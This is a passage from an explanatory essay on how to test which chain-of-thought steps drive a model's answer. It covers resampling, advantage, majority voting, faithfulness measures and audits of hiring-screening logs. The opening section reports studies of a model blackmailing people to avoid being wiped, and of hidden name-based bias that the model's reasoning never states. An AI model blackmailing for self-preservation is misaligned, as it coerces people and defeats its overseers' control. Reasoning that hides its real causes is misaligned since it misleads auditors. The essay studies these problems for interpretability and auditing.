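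The result is stronger because the researchers counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score. But the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, so removing a sentence about survival didn't remove whatever might lead a model to protect itself. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation occurs in current models. The finding does count against inferring a self-preservation motive from a sentence about survival.

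### Edits the model could have written

Before resampling became common, researchers usually tested a chain of thought by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues call an inserted sentence *off-policy* if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and *on-policy* if the model plausibly could. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and keep those with the meaning they want.

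They inserted sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives into chains from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Off-policy sentences usually changed the final outcome very little. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The table shows the percentage of inserted sentences that had no visible effect on the reasoning immediately after them, with results for mathematics problems in the last column.

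| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model's reasoning | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

The pattern reverses in mathematics, where the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Resampled sentences still had the highest average effect of the four, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, so when they did have an effect, it was often large. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

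When a handwritten sentence changes nothing in a decision like the screening example, that is weak evidence that its idea is unimportant, because the sentence may not have fitted the text around it.

### Reasoning transplanted from a hinted prompt

A chain of thought can also omit a cause of the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the suggested answer's share by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

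They then copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint and ran 100 rollouts, did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually without a sudden jump. They conclude that the hint had slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, which they call "nudged reasoning". An auditor might therefore find no false sentence in such a chain.

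Part of the rise comes from selecting chains that end in B, since any such chain will tend to make B more likely as it goes on, whether or not a hint influenced it. Transplanting unhinted chains that also ended in B would show how much of the rise to attribute to the hint. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint, and this comparison doesn't have the same problem.

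### Reasons in the résumé experiment

In the experiment described earlier, which is the closest to the screening example, Qwen3-8B assessed IT candidates on eight selected prompts. Macar and colleagues made four versions of each résumé, with names stereotypical of Black or White men or women, and generated 500 chains of thought for each version. They resampled only once from each sentence, which reveals almost nothing about that sentence on its own, so they grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters of similar meaning and averaged the change in the "yes" rate over each cluster.

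They list the clusters with the strongest effects on each résumé. These are some of the example sentences, with the change in the chance of "yes" in percentage points:

| Sentence | Change | Résumés listed |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +1.9 to +7.5 | 7 |
| "So maybe he's overqualified." | +1.0 to +1.3 | 4 |
| "The candidate is John Smith." | −2.6 to +1.5 | 5 |
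| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 | 1 |

A reader would probably not have guessed these effects. Mentioning that the candidate was bilingual reduced the chance of an interview more than any other sentence in the list. Sentences calling the candidate "overqualified" slightly raised the chance, although other remarks about seniority lowered it by up to 3.4 points. The question about interviewing may have helped because it made clear that the decision was only about an interview, not a hire. The smaller effects should be read with caution, because the list gives no margins of error and stating the candidate's name seems to help on some résumés and hurt on others.

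Counting which sentences accompany a rejection would be misleading about their effect. Ninety-nine percent of the chains that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no", but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already made that answer nearly certain.

Sentences that hurt a candidate's chances also appeared more or less often depending on the name. Across the clusters, the difference in frequency between Black women and White men correlated with the effect on "yes" at 0.25. In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions, but this was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but comparing many chains could still show where the bias entered.

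### Importance as advantage

KL divergence measures how much the answers change but not in which direction, and it also counts shifts between answers other than the recorded one. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid both problems by borrowing a quantity from reinforcement learning called *advantage*. Let V be the probability that a rollout from a given point ends in the recorded answer. The advantage of a step is

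```
A = V(just after the step) − V(just before it)
```

In the earlier example, writing "been" after "The applicant has" raised the chance of "no" from 0.3 to 0.5, so its advantage was 0.2. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the advantages in a chain add up to 1 minus the starting probability. If the chance of "no" was 0.3 before the reasoning began, the advantages of the steps leading to the recorded "no" total 0.7. Advantage is therefore well suited to finding where random sampling changed the odds of the final answer in a single trajectory.

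Advantage also differs from asking what would have happened without a step. Suppose the model writes a sentence about missing experience 95 times in 100, after which the chance of "no" is 0.5, and that any other sentence would make it 0.1. Before the step, the chance is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.48. The advantage is only 0.02, although replacing the sentence would lower the chance of "no" by 0.4. Du and colleagues prove the general relation, where π is the probability of writing the step:

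```
A = (1 − π) · (effect of this step compared with all others)
```

A step that the answer depends on can therefore have almost no advantage if the model was going to write it anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly, where each calculation may be necessary but is also predictable.

### Finding the steps that changed the odds

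Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from every step of the chains that three small Qwen3 models wrote for 180 mathematics problems, with ten responses to each problem. Fifty rollouts are too few to compare individual pairs of neighbouring steps, because only changes of about 0.28 or more can be detected reliably.

The researchers solve this by assuming that V stays level for a while and then jumps. A change-point method finds the levels and pools all the rollouts within each, so 25 steps at one level provide 1,250 rollouts. They call a step *consequential* if there is at least a 95 percent probability that it changed V by more than 0.1 and the jump can be traced to that step alone. To check the method, they identified consequential steps with half the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Between 97 and 99 percent passed, compared with 10 to 36 percent of those found by looking at differences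 between neighbouring steps.

The method can mistake a gradual change for a sudden one. In simulations where V rose steadily over five steps, it usually attributed the rise to a single step. An estimated 4 to 13 percent of the real chains had gradual rises, which were most common when the model reasoned at length before answering.

The wording of a reasoning step may reveal little about how much the step affects the final answer. In one step of a geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error "in the problem setup" and would check again. In another, it suspected an error "in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both look like routine checks, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

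### How well readers identify the important steps

One pair of sentences could be an unusual case, so Du and colleagues tested how well language models can find consequential steps by reading. The models saw the problem, the correct answer, the full response and the step to rate. The score was higher when the ratings put consequential steps first. Fewer than 2 percent of the steps were consequential, so random ratings would score about 0.02. Because the labels contain sampling noise, even perfect ratings would score below 1, at an estimated 0.6 or so.

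The best judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065. Training judges for the task raised their scores to about 0.3 on responses with wrong answers, but only to between 0.065 and 0.10 on correct ones. Wrong responses may be easier to judge partly because the consequential step is often the last one, where the model suddenly states an answer that its reasoning didn't support.

Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar result with a different definition, in which a step is important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified steps correctly at most 60 percent of the time, where guessing would get 50 percent. Classifiers that used the reasoning model's activations were right at least 80 percent of the time. When the researchers removed steps in the order Gemini ranked them, least important first, they had to keep more of the text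 than when they removed steps in random order. This happened with all five reasoning models on both sets of problems.

These judges are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better. The activation classifiers also had an advantage because the labels came from a method that uses the reasoning model's internals, although the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a control. Both studies cover only mathematics. Still, both indicate that a fluent reader can follow every step without knowing which ones the answer depended on.

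Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, compared the two kinds of link directly. In 1,260 reasoning texts, they marked which earlier step each step follows from, checks or contradicts, as a reader would. They then tested whether the masking scores from *Thought Anchors*, which come from blocking the model's attention to a sentence, could predict these links. On competition mathematics, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest earlier ones.

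This could mean that the model's computation doesn't follow the logic of its text, or that masking mostly measures how close together two steps are. Lee and colleagues didn't test resampling, so their result doesn't count against it. Bogdan and colleagues had found that masking and resampling scores agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too low for masking to replace resampling, even though masking takes less compute.

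Errors in a chain of thought are also weaker evidence about the final answer than they seem. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6 percent of erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought, and 14.4 percent led to a wrong answer. An applicant who finds a false statement in the screening model's reasoning should therefore first check whether the answer relied on it.

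### What resampling costs and what it leaves out

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Chains in *Thought Anchors* average about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 rollouts from each sentence of a chain that long would take roughly 30 million tokens if the rollouts were about as long as the text they replaced. For this reason, Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs, and Du and colleagues excluded chains of more than 600 steps.

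The results also depend on what counts as a similar sentence. Both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* set the threshold at the median similarity in their data, so half of all sentence pairs count as different by definition. Requiring higher similarity would count more restatements as alternatives, while requiring less would leave fewer rollouts to compare. If the model writes nearly the same sentence in 95 of 100 rollouts, only about five show what happens without it. Advantage needs no similarity threshold, but it measures something different.

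Resampling works best when answers vary, and most of these experiments used only prompts whose answers did. The problems in *Thought Anchors*, the hinted questions and the eight hiring prompts were all screened for variability, so they can't show how often an ordinary chain contains a decisive sentence. Du and colleagues didn't screen their problems this way, and found that fewer responses had a consequential step on easy benchmarks than on hard ones.

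Anyone who claims that a sentence led to the "no" is also claiming something about what would have happened without it, and one chain of thought can't test that. A defender of explaining only the given response might object that the rollouts are beside the point, because nobody read them and the company acted on one chain of thought. This objection has some force against the résumé clusters, which show how a kind of sentence affects decisions on average, not what it did in one applicant's case. It is weaker against advantage, because the recorded text up to each step stays fixed and the rollouts only serve to estimate how likely the recorded answer was at that point.

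### When the answer was nearly certain from the start

If the chance of "no" was already 0.99 before the model wrote anything, the advantages of all the steps add up to just 0.01. Unless the chance fell at some point and recovered, no sentence changed it much, even one that sounds decisive.

Such chains may be common. Du and colleagues found that when the smallest model reasoned at length, the correct answer was more likely than not at every step in 61 percent of its responses, up from 24 percent without the extended reasoning. This means many problems were largely decided before the first step, although an answer that is more likely than not is still far from certain.

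A short addition to the prompt can have the same effect. The researchers gave this model 100 online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and 58 percent of the responses contained a consequential step. When the researchers added to the prompt that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15 percent, and the model agreed with the expert 95 times. In one example, the model weighed intentions and consequences for several paragraphs, although the probability that it would give its final answer was close to 1 throughout.

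Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for early decisions inside the model using the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token probabilities. They compared when the correct answer became likely inside the model with when the text first stated it. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on only 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised while the model went on writing. Replacing the text at such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it is less informative about how a model settles on a wrong one.

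The model may need its reasoning even when its answer is nearly certain, because it may work through the application the same way almost every time, as with the logical expression. Making the model answer immediately can help to show whether it needed the reasoning. If it still answers "no" 99 times in 100, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. If it answers "yes" half the time, the model needed the reasoning. In both cases, the applicant would learn more from changes to the application than from changes to the reasoning, because nearly everything that made this answer likely was in place before the reasoning began.

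### Maps of many chains

Resampling one chain explores only the routes that branch off from it. Several projects in 2026 instead sample many complete chains for one prompt and combine them into a map. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a method that splits each chain into steps and merges beginnings whose meanings are similar enough, producing a graph of the routes. In one school mathematics problem, two chains reach the right answer by different calculations. Greedy decoding would follow only one route through such a graph.

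*SliceGraph* (2026) maps runs by the model's internal activity instead of its wording, linking parts of different runs that activate many of the same units. Similarity is the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both steps. If two steps each activate 60 units and share 40, their similarity is 40/80 = 0.5. In its comparisons, maps based on sentence meaning mixed groups of routes that the activations kept apart, so two steps can look alike to a reader while the model is doing different things.

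For the screening tool, a map could group the rejections by reason and show which group the recorded run belongs to. It would also show which steps come before them on each route, such as "Therefore, the answer is no", but not whether any of those steps caused the rejections. To find out, the analyst would have to resample where the routes divide.

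## Explaining an answer chosen by majority vote

The company may generate many chains of thought for each application and return the answer that most of them reach. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this decoding policy, called self-consistency. An applicant who asks why the tool returned "no" is then asking about an answer that several different chains of thought produced together.

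### Sampling, extracting and counting

The system samples several chains at a temperature above zero, because greedy decoding would produce nearly the same chain every time. A parser then extracts the final answer from each chain, and the system returns the most common one. The method relies on the idea that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. With 40 chains per problem, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 56.5 percent under greedy decoding.

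The vote estimates which answer a has the highest total probability over all possible reasoning texts r:

```
P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r, a | x)
```

The reasoning drops out of this sum, so two chains with opposite arguments count the same if they end in the same answer.

The result also depends on how the parser groups the answers, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out. If five chains end in "yes", four in "no" and two in "unsure", "yes" wins. But if the company counts "unsure" as a rejection, the applicant loses by six votes to five.

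Many newer versions weight the votes. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, ask the model after each chain whether its answer is right, and give more weight to chains for which the model is more likely to reply "right". In tests on nine models, ten weighted votes were as accurate as about 19 unweighted ones. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) learns the weights from how the model's confidence changes along the chain. *ParaTempo* (2026) stops generating once one answer has enough weighted support, and *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) has chains revised using the emerging consensus before the final count.

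The weights may not help much. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none significantly beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Taubenfeld and colleagues' best method improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percent for the same number of chains, and a strict test on one benchmark could easily miss a gain that small. But even without the correction, only five of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain voting, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

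Plain voting may also be less useful than it was. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from voting on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse, because these models already solve many of the problems in one attempt.

Weighting the votes also complicates the explanation, because an answer with fewer votes can win. If five "yes" chains have a weight of 0.9 each and six "no" chains have a weight of 0.7 each, "yes" wins by 4.5 to 4.2. If the chains were revised using the consensus, some of the agreement may come from the revision.

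### How eleven votes change the size of an effect

Suppose that the screening model reasons first and must then answer "yes" or "no". Each chain says "yes" with probability p, and the company takes the majority of 11 chains. The probability that "yes" wins is

```
P("yes" wins) = Σ_(k=6…11) C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11−k)
```

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k chains say "yes". If p is 0.6, "yes" wins about 75 percent of the time. If an edit to the application lowers p to 0.45, it wins about 37 percent of the time. An effect of 15 points on one chain has become an effect of 39 points on the returned answer.

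| Number of chains | "Yes" wins if p = 0.60 | "Yes" wins if p = 0.45 | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 22 points |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 39 points |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 82 points |

The edit affects the majority vote more than a single chain because it changes all eleven chains at once. One chain decides the result only if the other ten split five to five, which happens 20 percent of the time when p is 0.6. Multiplying 20 percent by eleven chains gives 2.2, so lowering p by one percentage point lowers the chance of an invitation by about 2.2 points. When p is 0.5, the chance falls by about 2.7 points.

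Voting can also shrink an effect. An edit that lowers p from 0.95 to 0.80 has the same 15-point effect on one chain, but "yes" still wins the vote 98.8 percent of the time. No fixed factor therefore converts an attribution for a chain into an attribution for the vote.

With two possible answers, ranking edits by their effect on p gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the chance that "yes" wins, because anything that raises p also raises that chance. With three answers, the two rankings can differ. Suppose the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unsure" are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and that deleting a line changes them to 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33. The deletion doesn't affect the probability that a chain ends in "no", but with enough votes it changes the returned answer from "yes" to "no".

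### Which reasoning to show the applicant

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues object in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) that voting makes a system harder to interpret because no single chain can count as the explanation. If "no" wins by seven votes to four, switching any one chain would leave the result unchanged, so none was decisive. If it wins by six to five, all six winning chains were decisive, and equally so. With p at 0.6, about 60 percent of rejections would be by six to five.

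The company still has to show the applicant something, and it has three obvious options.

| Display | What it states truly | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One winning chain | The model wrote this text, and it ended in the returned answer | The other chains, the dissent and how the company picked this one |
| A summary of the winning chains | Which reasons they gave, if the summary is accurate | The dissent, and often the disagreement among the winners |
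| The vote count | How many chains reached each answer | Every reason |

The differences matter most when the winning chains contradict one another. Suppose seven chains end in "no" and four in "yes". Four of the seven give the reason that the applicant is overqualified, and the other three that the applicant has too little experience. An applicant who sees one of the first four might remove some experience from the application, which would strengthen the argument in the other three. The company could also show the applicant whichever winning chain sounds most respectable, unless it has committed in advance to a rule such as picking one at random.

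A summary could report both reasons, but it might combine them into "the applicant's experience does not match the role". That statement fits all seven chains but omits that the applicant has too much experience according to some and too little according to others.

Yoran and colleagues built a system in which a second model reads five chains and writes a single explanation. They judged over 82 percent of its explanations to be high quality, and its answers were more accurate than a vote of five on all seven of their datasets. But the second model also chooses its own answer, so it explains that answer rather than the one chosen by the vote. In one example with three chains, the majority answer is that the film director Brad Peyton didn't need to know about seismology. The second model combines facts from all three chains, including that Peyton directed a film about an earthquake, and answers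 that he did.

The vote count of "seven to four" shows the dissent but overstates how much the chains agreed. If the four "yes" chains found neither fault, seven of the 11 chains did not consider the applicant overqualified, and eight did not consider them too inexperienced. A separate majority vote on each reason would then have rejected both, and the applicant would have got an interview.

Counting reasons as well as answers would show this. The company could report four votes for "no, overqualified", three for "no, too little experience" and four for "yes". *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) counts support for individual steps by merging the chains into a graph. The method uses the graph to choose answers, and with 12 chains per question it was right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for voting. The gain is small, but the graph could also show an applicant which steps most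 chains shared. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well the claims in the winning chains agree, which would warn the company of disagreement before it published a summary.

Even this fuller display shows only the reasons stated in the chains. It doesn't show whether a stated reason affected its chain's answer. Finding that out requires tests such as resampling.

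### Voting as an estimate of the likeliest answer

In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat voting as a Monte Carlo estimate of the answer distribution, from which the system keeps only the mode, the most probable answer. As the number of chains grows, the returned answer settles on the mode, whether that answer has probability 0.51 or 0.99.

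*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on how reliably this happens. For K votes, m possible answers and a gap of γ between the probabilities of the top two answers,

```
P(the vote returns the mode) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) · exp(−K·γ² / 2)
```

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee. When "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the gap is 0.2, and the formula guarantees 95 percent reliability with 150 votes. The bound is conservative, since about 65 votes are enough in practice.

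This makes voting attractive to anyone who dislikes leaving decisions to a random draw. When p is 0.6, a vote over 101 chains would reject the applicant only 2 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single chain. An explanation of the answer then has to say why "yes" is the mode, and it can mostly ignore the draws. With 11 chains, it also has to account for the draws, because the vote would still reject the applicant a quarter of the time.

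The mode also depends on the sampling temperature. On mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single chains less accurate but made a majority vote over many chains more accurate, with the best results often near T = 1. Lower temperatures worked better when the vote included only a few chains.

They also propose that the leading answer is probably the mode if its lead, as a share of the N votes, is at least 1.16/√N, or 0.35 for 11 votes. A vote of eight to three passes with a lead of 0.45. But if the model were evenly split, "no" would still get at least eight of 11 votes 11 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent the rule is supposed to allow. The error arises because the rule treats the two counts as independent, although with only two answers, each vote for one is a vote the other doesn't get. A vote of nine to two would meet the 5 percent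 standard.

The winner's share of the vote is also misleading in small samples. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, show that it overestimates the probability of the model's most likely answer on average, because chance helps determine which answer wins. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the winner gets an average of 62 percent of 11 votes. The share of pairs of chains that agree is an unbiased estimate of how often two new chains would agree.

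### Agreement on a wrong answer

A large majority is evidence that another vote would give the same result. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that a large majority doesn't certify that the result is correct. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the majority vote return that answer more consistently.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a single sample with a vote of 64 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. When Qwen's answers agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. The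 questions are too hard for these small models, so the figures would probably be better for a strong current model.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reasoning can make the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model usually got wrong, by a factor of 2.7, and the two effects on the gain from voting roughly cancelled out.

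Khanbayov and Kurban give a condition under which agreement guarantees that the mode is correct. If no wrong answer ever has more than 1/L of the total probability of error, an answer with a probability above 1/L must be right. When errors split evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. With only "yes" and "no", there is one wrong answer, so L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees a correct answer. The same is true of the screening tool, if a hiring decision has a correct answer.

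Checking whether the sampled reasons agree helps only a little in telling whether a unanimous answer is correct. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each of a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set meant for experts, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers expected the reasons behind a wrong answer to diverge, because the model would have no real knowledge to base them on. A score based on this idea ranked a correct unanimous answer above a wrong one only 59 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

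Challenging the model worked somewhat better. When the researchers retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked again, the majority vote changed for only 14 to 27 percent of the wrong answers, and for 3 to 6 percent of the correct ones.

Agreement among chains is also weak evidence that they state the real reasons for their answers, because a hidden influence can affect every chain. If a candidate's name lowered p from 0.6 to 0.45 and no chain mentioned it, voting would make the decision more consistent but increase the name's unstated effect from 15 percentage points to 39.

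### A test of faithfulness under voting

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether voting makes reasoning more faithful. He gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and sampled 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem at a temperature of 0.7. For each chain, he also asked the model to give only the number, without reasoning, at temperature zero. A chain scored 1 for faithfulness if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 if they matched, on the theory that reasoning that doesn't change the answer may have been written to justify one the model already had.

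| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains, becoming more faithful but less accurate. The design can't support this conclusion, because the model writes each chain separately, without knowing how many others there will be, and the score is an average over chains. The expected score is therefore the same for 1, 5 or 20 chains, and more chains should only make the estimate more precise. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large to be due to chance, so something else in the experiment must have changed.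 An accuracy of 74.3 percent is also impossible on 100 problems, which suggests that some results were missing.

Mistakes also raise the score. If the model gives the right number immediately but then makes an arithmetic error in its chain, the two answers differ and the chain counts as faithful. The same happens when the parser misreads the chain's answer. This is a serious flaw, because Angdembay and colleagues found that 69 percent of the reasoning that annotators marked as unfaithful came with a wrong answer.

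The difference in temperature adds to the problem. Suppose the screening model always answers "yes" when it responds immediately at temperature zero, while its sampled chains end in "no" 40 percent of the time. The score would be 0.4 even if those rejections came from random draws and the stated reasons had nothing to do with them.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed the original early-answering test, which cuts a chain off after each sentence and records when the answer stops changing. Mehta kept only the comparison between answers with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also used this simpler comparison, to study models of different sizes, but they warned that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning which changes the answer can be unfaithful. Bentham and Stringham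 (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the study of model sizes with three other families of models. After they adjusted the scores for models' preferences for certain answer choices, the scores closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), so the comparison may measure ability more than faithfulness.

Plain voting can't make any chain more or less faithful, because it happens after the model has written them all. It only determines which chains are on the winning side. A better experiment would compare the faithfulness of winning and losing chains for the same question, using a test that doesn't treat an error as evidence of faithfulness.

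## What an auditor may conclude from one trajectory

Suppose the screening model reasons before it answers, and an auditor receives the log of one run. The log contains the application, some reasoning that mentions the employment gap, and the answer "no". If the log is authentic, the auditor knows that this system can produce this response to this application under the settings in use that day.

One trajectory in which something happens is enough to refute a claim that it never happens. If a company has told a regulator that its tool never produces comments on an applicant's age, and the logged reasoning contains one, the company was wrong, however rare such comments are.

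But an auditor would need evidence beyond the log to establish how often the tool rejects this applicant, whether the employment gap caused the rejection, or what another applicant would have received.

| Further evidence | What the auditor can then establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The decoding policy | Whether chance played a part, and which rules limited the possible responses | How likely each response was |
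| The model's weights and the decoding policy | How probable the recorded text was, and which lines of the application made it more so | How often the reasoning ends in "no", until someone samples it |
| Reruns of the same application | How often the tool rejects this applicant | Why it does so, and how it treats other people |
| Reruns of edited applications | How much a line changes the rejection rate | Whether that line decided the recorded run |
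| Resampling from points in the log | Where in the reasoning the chance of "no" rose or fell | Which facts in the application led the reasoning there |

Reruns are the easiest of these to get, because they require only permission to use the tool, but they are informative about the recorded decision only if the model and settings haven't changed since.

### Rates from a few runs

An auditor can learn something about the failure rate from a single run, provided that nobody chose the run for its outcome. Suppose the auditor picks one run at random and finds a failure in it, such as a remark about age. If the failure rate were below 5 percent, a random run would contain a failure less than 5 percent of the time. The auditor can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at least 5 percent. A run without a failure rules out only rates above 95 percent at the same confidence.

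If n runs are all clean, the upper bound is the rate p at which that would happen 5 percent of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),   or about 3/n when n is large
```

| Unselected runs | Upper bound if none fails | Lower bound if at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.09% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The 95 percent describes how often the method is right over all runs, including those without a failure. The method can be wrong much more often among the runs that failed. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 screening tools fail 1 percent of the time and the remaining one fails half the time. One random run of each tool would produce, on average, about ten failures from the good tools and half a failure from the bad one. An auditor who concluded after every failure that the tool's failure rate was at least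 5 percent would be wrong about 95 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore also consider what they already know about similar tools.

A failure rate also depends on which applicants are sampled. Three hundred reruns of one application bound the failure rate for that applicant, while single runs for 300 randomly chosen applicants bound the average rate over all applicants. The second design can miss a small group that the tool treats badly every time. If the tool always fails for one applicant in 200, there is still a 22 percent chance that none of the 300 runs fails.

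These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody can verify this through a closed model's interface. If the service returned a stored answer to repeated requests, 300 clean reruns would provide no more evidence than one.

### Selected logs

Few logs reach an auditor at random. The applicant complained because the answer was "no", and a company defending its tool will prefer to show runs that went well. A failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. An auditor who received only the log of that failure and treated it as a random run would put the rate at 5 percent or more, at least fifty times too high. If the auditor knew that someone had searched 1,000 runs to find it, the lower bound would be only 0.005 percent. Clean logs can mislead just as badly, since a tool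 that fails 99 times in 100 still produces some clean runs that the company can show.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

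A request counts toward the larger figures if even one response in 10,000 is harmful, so these figures don't show that the models usually comply. They also depend heavily on the automated judge that labels responses as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 on average, 63 percent of requests would have at least one response labeled harmful even if every response were harmless.

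A rate for each request is more useful, but estimating a small rate by sampling the model directly takes many responses. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a copy of the model altered to make harmful responses more likely. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful text has probability 0.1 in the altered model and 0.0001 in the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This method requires the model's weights, so an applicant's lawyer could not use it on a commercial model.

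A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would produce an average of one harmful output a day, but about 37 percent of days would have none. Angell and colleagues write that these queries would on average produce at least one harmful output each day, which can be misread to mean that every day would have one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

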